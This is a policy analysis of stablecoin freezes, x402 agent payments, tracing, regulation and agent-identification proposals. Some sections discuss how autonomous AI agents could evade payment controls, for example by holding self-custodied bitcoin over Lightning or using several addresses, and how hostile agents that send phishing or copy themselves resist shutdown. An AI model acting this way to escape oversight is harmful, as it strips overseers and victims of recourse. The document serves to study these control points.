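Circle lists two grounds for blocking an address: a threat to the security of USDC itself, such as a stolen key that lets someone create new tokens, and a law or legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle. Its USDC terms are broader and, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*, let it block addresses that it decides, "in its sole discretion", may be tied to illegal activity.

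Circle kept to the narrower policy in April 2026, when thieves took more than $270 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency platform. Fortune (2026) reports that they converted the money into USDC before moving it off the Solana blockchain, and that many customers blamed Circle for not freezing it. Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, reportedly said that freezing users' funds at the company's discretion would create a "moral quandary". In *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), published nine days after the theft, Circle concedes that the tools for faster intervention exist but argues that the law doesn't yet fully authorize their use.

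Drift wasn't the only case. Gizmodo cites the blockchain investigator ZachXBT, who criticized Circle for failing to help victims in the first hours after several thefts since 2022. Those thefts took more than $420 million, though a freeze might not have saved all of it.

Tether freezes funds more readily. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Tether grants some police requests without a court order. The law firm EMM Legal says in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that Tether sometimes acts on its own analysis of blockchain activity before police ask. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a January 2026 freeze of $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. In April, Tether froze over $344 million in coordination with US authorities. By then, it was working with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries, according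 to FXStreet (2026).

The two companies' records reflect this difference. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined every block the issuers had placed on Ethereum addresses up to August 2025. It then excluded blocks that the issuers later lifted, tokens frozen only to recover them for their owners, shared services, and addresses that had never held the token. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, by AMLBot, which sells compliance tools, covers Tether on both Ethereum and another network, Tron, as does BlockSec.

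| Issuer | Source | Period | Networks | Addresses | Value frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Wu and colleagues | November 2017 to August 2025 | Ethereum | 1,990 after filtering | $1.41 billion |
| Circle | Wu and colleagues | Up to August 2025 | Ethereum | 123 after filtering | $108 million |
| Tether | AMLBot | 2023–2025 | Ethereum and Tron | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| Circle | AMLBot | Launch of USDC to early 2026 | Not given | About 372 | About $109 million |
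| Tether | BlockSec | 2025 | Ethereum and Tron | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |

On Ethereum, where both companies' records cover roughly the same years, Tether froze 13 times as much as Circle. Tether had only about twice as much in circulation there in early 2026, which explains little of the gap. Differences in the companies' freezing policies probably explain more, although criminals may also have preferred Tether's token, USDT.

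Almost all x402 payments use USDC, so Circle's stricter policy matters most for machine payments. Those payments mostly happen on Base, Solana and Polygon, while most of these figures come from Ethereum and Tron. None of the freezes described here is known to have targeted an AI agent buying inference.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Circle always has a legal order when it blocks an address. Wu and colleagues linked only 33 of the 123 addresses Circle had blocked to a public US sanctions listing or court record, though sealed orders could account for many of the others. For about 70% of the addresses blocked by either company, the researchers found no sanctions listing, lawsuit or sign of phishing that explained the block.

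### How quickly a freeze takes effect

Circle can freeze USDC quickly once it has a court order, but getting the order takes longer. In August 2025, a Wisconsin court told Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC stolen from a man by someone he believed was his girlfriend, and ICIJ reports that Circle complied immediately. Scott Simons, a detective who consulted on the case, told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a police request or the court order came after the money had gone.

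Tether can sometimes freeze an address without an order, but the freeze isn't immediate. Several keyholders must approve it, which BlockSec explains leaves a gap between when a freeze is proposed and when it takes effect. The freeze is also an ordinary blockchain transaction, so it has to wait to be processed. Wu and colleagues found cases in which a transfer out of the address went through first, even though the issuer had submitted the freeze earlier.

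By the time a block took effect, 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were empty. Another 12.6% of the USDT addresses and 5.7% of the USDC addresses held less than $1,000. Some owners may have spent the money without knowing a block was coming.

Freezing addresses a few minutes sooner would have stopped little of the money from leaving. Wu and colleagues identified large transfers that might have been attempts to avoid a freeze. These came to about $1.73 billion in USDT in the 88 days before an address was frozen, but only a tenth of that left in the last 26.5 hours. Transfers in the final four minutes occurred in only nine cases in nearly eight years. To stop most of these transfers, an issuer would have had to identify the addresses days or weeks earlier.

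An agent's money can also run out in the meantime. If it holds $B$ dollars and spends $r$ dollars an hour, a freeze after $t$ hours catches at most

$$\max(0,\ B - rt)$$

unless more money comes in. An agent that starts with $600, as the OpenLife agents did, and spends a dollar an hour would have $528 left after three days. An agent with $50 would have nothing left. Few prosecutors would go to court over $50 anyway, so Circle's policy gives little protection against an agent that is harmful but poor, unless the authorities have a broader case.

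### Freezes that hit the wrong address

Mistakes can happen even when an issuer waits for a court order. On 23 March 2026, nine days before the Drift theft, Circle blocked 16 addresses under a sealed order in a US civil case, without warning the owners. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) describes the owners as working businesses that were not under sanctions, including online casinos, currency brokers and payment processors.

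One address belonged to a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, in this case Ethereum and the Internet Computer. Its users could no longer withdraw USDC to Ethereum, including thousands with no connection to the lawsuit. AMLBot suspects that automated tracing software had grouped the bridge with the businesses whose money passed through it, and that nobody checked the result by hand. This is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because the court's file is sealed.

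Circle unfroze one wallet, which held about 131,000 USDC, after three days. Basu (2026), in *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*, reports that Circle had unfrozen five wallets by 28 March, again according to ZachXBT. Even a short freeze could badly hurt a business that pays its suppliers daily. An agent whose wallet was frozen would have to stop buying inference, perhaps halfway through a job for a customer.

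Circle says it may object to an order to block an address that holds many customers' funds, but only if it judges that the block would threaten USDC. It can lift a block after the authority confirms that the order no longer applies. That procedure might help a company with lawyers, but it offers little to someone whose agent had $20 in its wallet.

Tether's broader discretion creates a similar risk without a judge's involvement. EMM Legal warns that a lawful exchange, fund or company can have its money frozen because of someone else's wrongdoing. Tether had unblocked 3.6% of the addresses it blocked in 2025 by the end of that year, according to BlockSec. That could mean Tether rarely makes mistakes, or that its users find mistakes hard to correct.

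Victims of theft complain instead that a freeze doesn't return their money. In the Wisconsin case, a judge signed a second order in December 2025 requiring Circle to cancel the stolen tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it couldn't do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour. Circle calls the charge meritless and disputes the court's jurisdiction. Joshua Cooper-Duckett, a tracing expert, told ICIJ that Circle could update its contract to allow cancellation, and Circle's documentation describes how it upgrades the contract.

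New York prosecutors point out that Circle still earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. By contrast, Tether says it has reissued $1.1 billion to replace illicitly obtained tokens. Circle has since told the Wisconsin court that it reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on how to compensate some victims.

### Facilitators, networks and sellers

If a facilitator refuses a payment, the money stays with the buyer. Coinbase says its facilitator screens addresses, which it must do within the few seconds a purchase takes. It is unclear whether Dexter and PayAI, the next two largest facilitators, do the same. Screening protects sellers that want it, but a seller that doesn't can use another facilitator or none.

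Address screening also reveals little about what a buyer does. In a security study, Ling and colleagues assume only that a facilitator checks the signature and balance at one moment, not that it tracks a buyer across sessions. A facilitator could therefore approve a thousand payments for writing phishing emails if the buyer's address wasn't on a screening list, and a newly generated address normally won't be.

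Ling and colleagues note that a centralized sequencer orders transactions on the networks where x402 runs. They discuss this as a way to reorder payments, but the sequencer's operator could presumably also leave a payment out. Bridge operators can keep money from leaving a network. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* describes how the board of the Gnosis bridge temporarily halted withdrawals of USDC and several other tokens during a November 2025 attack on Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service. The halt protected users but also delayed anyone who needed to move money for an unrelated reason.

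A seller receives the prompt along with the payment, so it can judge a buyer by its behaviour. It can refuse the next request as soon as it recognizes a problem, without waiting for a legal order. It can also cancel the buyer's prepaid credit. Circle can no longer freeze those funds at the buyer's address because the USDC has already moved to the seller.

When a reseller is involved, the company running the model probably doesn't know which address paid for a prompt. It can ask the reseller to remove one customer, or it can cut off the reseller's API key, which would stop all of the reseller's customers at once. The risk of losing the key gives resellers a good reason to watch their buyers. Cutting off access is also the strongest control over a model whose weights are private, but to use it well, the company has to recognize harmful requests among many harmless ones.

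### From an address to an agent

Freezing an agent's money requires knowing the agent's address, and investigators can start looking for it on the public ledger. On Base, a facilitator submits the x402 payment, so the facilitator's address appears as the sender. Ling and colleagues found the real payer by checking who had signed the authorization. An investigator can then trace the money back to the wallet that funded the payer, and then to the wallet that funded that one.

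If the trail reaches an exchange, the exchange should have a customer's name. That customer may be the agent's developer, someone who sold the USDC to another person, or the operator of a service that supplies wallets to hundreds of customers. Ling and colleagues warn that common funding does not by itself prove common control. AMLBot's explanation of the March freeze shows what can happen when someone treats a connection as proof.

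It is harder to show that a particular agent made the payment. Most of that evidence is not on the blockchain. The seller's logs may connect the paying address with a prompt and a network address. The network address may lead to a hosting company, whose records may name the customer who rented the server. The server itself may contain the wallet's key. An investigator would need help from each company, possibly in different countries, before the logs were deleted.

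Resellers can split this evidence between a company that knows who paid and another that runs the model. Attribution is harder still when two copies of an agent share a key, because their payments come from one address and the ledger can't show which copy made a purchase. Payments from a single agent may also look unrelated if it uses several addresses. An investigator could reasonably conclude that an address belonged to a developer's project and still not know which running program to stop.

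Tracing works best when money leaves the blockchain. Wu and colleagues followed $4.05 billion sent from addresses that issuers later blocked. At least $309 million reached exchanges that comply with identity rules, while services that obscure the trail or ask for no identification received about $40 million. Most of the rest went to addresses the researchers couldn't identify. The people moving this money apparently wanted to be able to sell it, even at the risk of giving an exchange their names.

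### One agent and four ways to pay

Suppose an agent has $50, enough to buy about 28,500 model calls from a reseller at $0.00175 each. Someone discovers that the agent is sending phishing messages and wants to stop its next purchase. In this example, the reseller accepts all four payment methods in the table, and the agent holds its own key in the two middle columns. The table leaves out the on-ramp because the agent already has the money.

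| Who could stop the purchase | Managed wallet with USDC | Self-custody with USDC | Bitcoin over Lightning, own node | Delegated card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind the agent | Yes, by ending its permission | Only with a copy of the key or access to the server | Only with a copy of the key or access to the server | Yes, by cancelling its access |
| Wallet company or bank | Yes | None involved | None involved | Yes |
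| Stablecoin issuer | Circle, by freezing the address | Circle, by freezing the address | None involved | None involved |
| Network operator | Possibly, by leaving out the payment | Possibly, by leaving out the payment | A forwarding node can refuse, but the payment may find another route | Yes, the card network |
| Facilitator or payment processor | Yes, if the seller uses one | Yes, if the seller uses one | None needed | Yes |
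| Seller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company running the model | Yes, through the reseller | Yes, through the reseller | Yes, through the reseller | Yes, through the reseller |

Payments from a managed wallet or a card are the easiest to stop. A victim could complain to the wallet company or bank, which knows its customer and can refuse the next payment without a court order. The person responsible for the agent can also cut off the agent's access in a few minutes.

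With self-custody, the complaint would have to go to Circle, which would ask for a legal order. At a dollar an hour, the agent would spend its $50 in just over two days, probably before the order arrived. The reseller could act sooner if someone told it which address was paying. A freeze would be more useful against an agent with a large balance or one that received all its income at the same address.

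Nobody can freeze the agent's bitcoin. The node at the other end of its Lightning channel could close the channel, but the agent would get its balance back on the public Bitcoin blockchain and could open a channel with another node. Individual Lightning payments never appear on the blockchain, so the investigator would rely even more on the seller's logs. But if the agent used a company's Lightning wallet, the company could refuse to make its payments.

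All four agents depend on the reseller and on the company that runs the model. They also need a server, whose host could switch them off. For the agent with bitcoin, these companies are the only practical points of control.

### Buyers that avoid control

Circle could stop almost all of today's x402 payments, and Coinbase's facilitator could refuse most of those on Base. This gives the two companies a great deal of power over ordinary buyers, who use these services for convenience and have no reason to look for others. They have less power over an agent or developer that chooses a payment method specifically because nobody can block it.

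Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. They seem right that payment controls can't rule such agents out, since at least three of the inference sellers described earlier already accept bitcoin as an alternative to USDC. But prevalence matters too. An agent that avoids USDC has fewer sellers to choose from, and its savings can lose value before it spends them. If that makes it harder for most agents to cover their costs, fewer will survive. Qu and colleagues reply that even a few could do serious harm if they were hard to shut down and could copy themselves.

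Wu and colleagues found that suspected evaders often used regulated exchanges, which gives only limited reassurance that AI agents could be traced. People generally need to turn cryptocurrency into bank money to pay rent or buy a car, but an agent that earns bitcoin and spends it on inference and servers might never need to use an exchange. In that case, no exchange would have its developer's name on file.

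## Legal duties on payment firms and proposals to identify agents

The GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027 and will require issuers to be able to freeze their tokens. Circle built this power into USDC's contract years before any US statute required it. The act does much less to identify the people or programs that spend the tokens.

### What the GENIUS Act requires of issuers

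The Act became law on 18 July 2025. It covers "payment stablecoins", tokens meant for payment that the issuer must redeem for a fixed sum. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), lists three kinds of permitted issuer: subsidiaries of insured banks, companies approved by a state, and companies approved by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Foreign issuers can register separately. USDC appears to fit the definition, but when regulators wrote their proposals in April 2026, they hadn't yet settled which tokens and companies would qualify.

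The OCC issued its main rule in October. It left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*, 2026). FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury agencies that handle money laundering and sanctions respectively, had proposed one in April. On 19 November, Keely (2026) reported in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* that the Treasury had sent its anti-money-laundering rules to the White House for final approval.

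| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act, including the ban on unauthorized issuers | Law | 18 January 2027 |
| OCC rule on licensing, reserves and redemption | Final | 18 January 2027 |
| FinCEN and OFAC rule on money laundering and sanctions | Awaiting White House approval | 12 months after final publication, as proposed |
| Customer identification rule | Proposed; final version expected in 2027 | 12 months after the final rule |
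| Ban on exchanges and similar firms dealing in non-compliant stablecoins | Law | 18 July 2028 |

Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives the dates for the bans. Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* (2026) and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) give those for the two unfinished rules. An issuer might therefore not have to follow the detailed rules on money laundering until early 2028, a year after the Act takes effect.

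The Act allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it can and does obey any "lawful order". According to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), this includes an order from a federal agency or court to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer. Circle told a Wisconsin court that it couldn't cancel stolen USDC and issue replacements, but a permitted issuer would apparently need to at least be able to cancel tokens. It is less clear whether an order from a state court, like Wisconsin's, would count as a lawful order.

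### Direct customers and everyone else

The proposed rules treat an issuer's sales and redemptions (the primary market) differently from payments between holders (the secondary market). Suppose an exchange buys USDC from Circle, a developer buys $50 of it from the exchange, and the developer's agent spends it on model calls. Circle would have to identify the exchange, and the exchange would have to identify the developer, but nobody would have to identify the agent.

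Texas Bankers Association's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoins* (2026) lists what an issuer would collect before opening an account: a name, an address, an identification number, and a date of birth or, for a company, a date of formation. A program has neither date unless someone sets up a company to run it. The issuer would also need a procedure for refusing customers whose identity it can't verify.

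*Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies considered a much broader duty, "global" checks on holders, but provisionally rejected it as unfeasible. The difference in scale helps explain why. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, FinCEN expects the identification rule to cover about 50 issuers at first, and FinCEN and OFAC note that many issuers deal directly with only a small number of large companies. Ling and colleagues' study of x402 found 457,400 wallets behind the unattributed payments on Base alone.

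The duty to intervene is broader than the duty to identify. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says issuers would need sanctions controls and the ability to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions in both the primary and secondary markets. They would have to report suspicious activity only in the primary market. If Circle noticed suspicious secondary-market activity in an agent's wallet, it would not have to report it, but it would have to stop a payment that broke US sanctions.

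The proposal might also affect the dispute over freezing stolen funds. After the Drift theft, Circle argued that the law didn't yet fully authorize faster freezes. The proposal would require issuers to have procedures for blocking transactions that violate federal or state law, and theft is plainly illegal. But the fact sheet doesn't specify how sure an issuer must be before it acts without an order.

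FinCEN proposes that issuers keep details of single transfers of $3,000 or more, so small purchases would create few records. An agent spending a dollar an hour on inference would take 125 days to spend that much in total.

### Wallet companies, facilitators and sellers

Older laws cover other US companies on the payment path. Federal rules treat a business as a money transmitter if it accepts money, or something that substitutes for it, from one person and passes it to another. FinCEN's 2019 guidance applies this definition to exchanges and custodial wallet companies, which must therefore run anti-money-laundering programmes. The definition doesn't cover people who hold their own keys and pay for their own purchases, or companies that only supply wallet software. Permitted stablecoin issuers would leave this category and follow their own rules, according to FindKnowDo's *OFAC and FinCEN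 Issue Proposal to Implement AML/CFT in the GENIUS Act*.

Facilitators don't clearly belong to either group. Their work sounds like a payment processor's. In *The x402 protocol and agentic commerce* (Philips, 2026), an engineer at Lead Bank calls the facilitator a "payment intermediary", but that describes its function and doesn't settle its legal status. In a basic x402 purchase, the facilitator never holds the USDC, so it arguably doesn't accept any money.

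States have their own licensing laws, and two Texas cases suggest why facilitators should be careful. In September 2026, the state's banking commissioner fined the exchange OKX $95,000 and the payment company Triple A $20,000 for alleged unlicensed money transmission. According to National Law Review's *Texas Banking Commissioner Penalizes 2 Crypto Firms for Unlicensed Money Transmission* (2026), Triple A allegedly processed payments so that merchants could accept and send stablecoins, a description that could also fit a facilitator. But the commissioner accused both companies of receiving stablecoins as well as transmitting them, and both settled without admitting a violation.

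Whether a facilitator is a money transmitter may depend on how it gets the seller paid. A facilitator that submits `exact` payments has a good argument that it receives no funds. The argument is weaker for one that controls buyers' deposits, or that collects a day's purchases and pays the seller later. No regulator is known to have ruled on x402 facilitators specifically, so it is unclear whether the company that submits most x402 payments on Base acts as a money transmitter by doing so.

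A seller that takes payment for its own service is normally not a money transmitter. A reseller of model calls should therefore not be one, but the operator of a Cashu mint might be, because the operator takes bitcoin from one person and pays it out to whoever presents the ecash.

Sanctions law covers all of these businesses. US companies may not deal with people whom OFAC has blocked, and OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a company that didn't know who its customer was. The proposed rule for stablecoin issuers would be the first US law to require a sanctions compliance programme, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Proposes Anti-Money Laundering and Sanctions Compliance Rules*. A US seller of inference therefore has no general duty to screen its buyers, but if it doesn't, it risks a penalty for selling to a blocked person.

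### European and international rules

Three European Union regulations cover the same path. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoin issuers since 30 June 2024 and to exchanges, custodial wallet companies and other service providers since 30 December 2024. It requires them to be authorized, though existing service providers had a transition period that ended on 1 July 2026 at the latest.

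A second regulation, on information accompanying transfers, also took effect on 30 December 2024. Service providers must send the names of the payer and recipient with a crypto transfer of any size. In principle, this applies even to a payment of a fraction of a cent between two custodial wallets. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to or from a self-custody address they say is their own, the provider must check that they control it. If an agent pays from self-custody to a seller's own wallet, there may be no service provider involved, in which case the regulation doesn't apply.

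The third is the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. It will ban service providers from keeping anonymous crypto accounts. The ban doesn't cover companies that supply self-custody software and have no access to users' keys.

Facilitators are also hard to classify under MiCA. It covers businesses that transfer crypto-assets between addresses on a client's behalf, but not those that merely confirm transactions as part of running a blockchain. A facilitator falls somewhere between the two because it submits, at the seller's request, a transfer that the buyer has signed.

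The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards that countries are expected to write into their own laws. The standards don't directly bind companies. FATF asks countries to license or register businesses that exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for others, and to make those businesses identify customers and pass on payment details. Countries may set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros for some of these duties. The standards largely exclude payments between two self-custody wallets, but FATF asks countries to assess the risk of these payments.

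| Party | United States | European Union | FATF standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Identify direct customers; be able to freeze in both markets, under the Act and proposed rules | Authorization and anti-money-laundering duties | Generally covered if a company runs the token |
| Exchange | Identify customers | Identify customers | Covered |
| Custodial wallet company | Identify customers | Identify customers | Covered |
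| Facilitator | Unsettled; sanctions apply | Unsettled; sanctions apply | Unsettled |
| Self-custody wallet | No identity check on the user; sanctions apply | No identity check on the user, but providers check some transfers | Largely outside |
| Seller of inference | No general duty to identify buyers; sanctions apply | No general duty to identify buyers; sanctions apply | Outside |

An agent that earns USDC and uses its own key to spend it on model calls might therefore never deal with a company that is clearly required to identify it.

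### When an agent has no owner

Software can't be a customer in law, so if an agent causes harm, the victim has to seek redress from a person or company. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which parents sued the developers of an AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide. A federal judge declined to dismiss the product liability claims, which allowed the case to continue but did not find the developers liable. The decision gave the chatbot no legal role of its own.

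Finding a responsible person gets harder the longer an agent runs by itself. Over time, the agent may change its methods and start copies whose behaviour has little to do with the original design. Qu and colleagues doubt that courts could always trace harm by such a copy to a particular developer. A developer who released the agent anonymously might be impossible to find.

One solution would be to give the agent a limited legal personality, as the law does for companies. A court could then fine the agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Qu and colleagues present this as a practical device that wouldn't give the agent human-like rights. But they warn that full personhood could become "a liability shield". A developer could release an agent to do something profitable and illegal, then tell the victims to sue the agent instead.

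They prefer to attach duties to the agent's money while keeping anyone who materially enables the agent, or benefits from it, liable for the rest of any loss. Most of the compensation would come from the people held liable. If an agent with $50 in its wallet cheats someone out of $10,000, seizing the wallet recovers half a percent of the loss. A $5,000 bond would cover half, but an agent that nobody controls has no reason to post one unless it can't do business without one. The wallet would also be hard to seize if the agent held bitcoin in self-custody.

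Qu and colleagues don't define who counts as an enabler. A developer who receives a share of the agent's profits would be an obvious case, and payments to the developer's wallet could be evidence of that share. Server hosts and inference sellers also earn money from the agent. Making them liable for everything the agent does would push them to identify every customer. If they were liable only after a warning, they would still have a reason to act on complaints, and this seems fairer to a seller that received a fraction of a cent.

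Liability may also fail to deter the people most likely to release such an agent. Qu and colleagues expect regulation to reduce deployments by law-abiding developers, but not to stop anonymous or malicious ones. They therefore want preventive measures, such as monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing power and requiring proof of a human in sensitive settings. These measures would also affect legitimate agents.

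### Five checks on an agent

In September 2026, US lawmakers discussed AI agents alongside stablecoins. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes the need to know who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money. Know Your Agent, named after banks' know-your-customer checks, is a proposal for collecting that information, along with what the agent may do.

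*Agent-to-Agent Finance* divides it into five checks. Identity covers who operates the agent and which legal person is ultimately responsible for it. Capability covers the model and tools the agent uses and how they were tested. Authority covers what the agent is allowed to do, including its spending limits. Provenance links an action to the instruction, data and software that led to it. Recourse covers who can pause the agent, dispute a payment or put things right.

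An agent may be able to spend $500 on model calls when its owner allowed only $20, and the payment itself doesn't show whether the owner authorized it. This is also a problem for banks. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Google's AP2 mandates are meant to provide evidence of that authorization.

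The checks also need repeating, because a new model or tool can change how an agent behaves while its wallet limits stay the same. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that regulated firms keep an "evidence envelope" for each payment, with the mandate, budget, price, delivery receipt and any decision to involve a human. There is no common format for this yet. The record seems worth its cost for a bank's trading agent, but it could easily cost more than the purchase when an agent buys a model call for $0.00175.

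### Registries that anyone can join

An online seller could look up a stranger's agent in a public registry, since it can't ask for the agent's internal audit file. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for such registries on Ethereum. It lets an agent publish its identity and a description of its services, collect feedback from those it has dealt with, and link to claims by third parties that have validated its work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* contrasts the purpose of ERC-8004 with that of x402, which handles the payment but gives no reason to trust the buyer or seller.

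Early results are poor. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that many registrations were placeholders with no active agent behind them. Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity, and most of the useful evidence came from a small group of agents. Operators can also invent feedback or exchange favourable reviews.

The table applies the five checks to the previous section's example of an agent that sends phishing messages. It covers three cases: the developer registered the agent accurately, the developer gave false details, or nobody registered it.

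| Check | Accurate registration | False registration | No registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leads to the developer | Leads to the wrong person or nobody, unless someone verified the details | Only an address, plus whatever the seller logged |
| Capability | The seller can compare the stated model and tools with the agent's behaviour | The listed software may not be what is running | The seller can judge only from the prompts |
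| Authority | A mandate or wallet policy shows what the developer allowed | Limits enforced by a wallet company still work, but a claimed mandate may be worthless | A valid signature shows control of the key and nothing more |
| Provenance | The developer's logs can link the messages to an instruction | The developer may have invented the logs, but the payments are real | Seller and server records may fill part of the gap |
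| Recourse | The developer can stop the agent and compensate victims | The seller can refuse it and Circle can freeze its USDC | The same, with no named person to pursue |

An accurate entry is useful because the developer can be held to it. But a developer who plans to send phishing messages won't volunteer one, so the first column mostly describes accidents and hijacked agents.

The false registration is the most dangerous of the three if sellers treat a listing as proof. A blockchain can show that the same key created an entry and made a payment, but not that the person named in the entry exists, so someone outside the blockchain has to check documents or contact the company. An agent with a bad record can also register again under a new key.

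A registry affects an agent that never registers only if sellers refuse unregistered buyers. If a few sellers refused, the agent would be inconvenienced, but nearly all would have to refuse to stop it from buying inference. Sellers that deliberately serve buyers without accounts have the least reason to refuse unregistered ones.

### The case for identification and its costs

The best argument for identifying agents is that it gives people someone to contact before resorting to a freeze. Most agents that go wrong probably belong to developers who would want to know. Marino and Juels add that pseudonymous payments make it hard to tell whether harmful activity comes from an agent or a person, and so to measure the problem. Identification could also benefit buyers, since sellers could offer them credit, refunds or answers streamed before payment settles.

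Privacy is the most serious objection. A seller of inference sees the prompts, which may contain medical questions, legal problems or a company's unfinished work. If the buyer's name were attached to them, a leak would reveal who asked. A public registry that linked a person to a wallet would also expose every payment the wallet had made. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests keeping the detailed evidence private but available to auditors. It also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a payment followed a policy without revealing the policy, but describes them as a specialized technique that can't replace proper oversight.

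Checks also cost money. If verifying a buyer costs $1 and a reseller keeps 10% of each $0.00175 call, the reseller would need about 5,700 calls from that buyer to recover the cost. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a seller of very cheap calls would resist verifying buyers. If one company verified the buyer for many sellers, the cost per sale would fall, but that company could shut the buyer out of all of them.

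A universal identity rule would also reduce open access. A developer without accepted identity documents, or in a country that a verification company doesn't serve, can buy model calls today with a key and some USDC. The rule would exclude that developer, while an agent whose operator had a convincing false identity could still pass the identity check.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends stricter checks for riskier purchases. An agent could make small purchases from an approved seller automatically, but a new counterparty or an unusually large payment would need human review. A seller applying this approach to strangers would ask for a name only when a buyer spends a lot or wants a model that could do serious harm. That seems better than checking every buyer, because it limits identification to the cases where it is most useful. However, a buyer could avoid a spending threshold by using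 several addresses unless the seller can link them, so restrictions on dangerous capabilities are likely to be harder to avoid.
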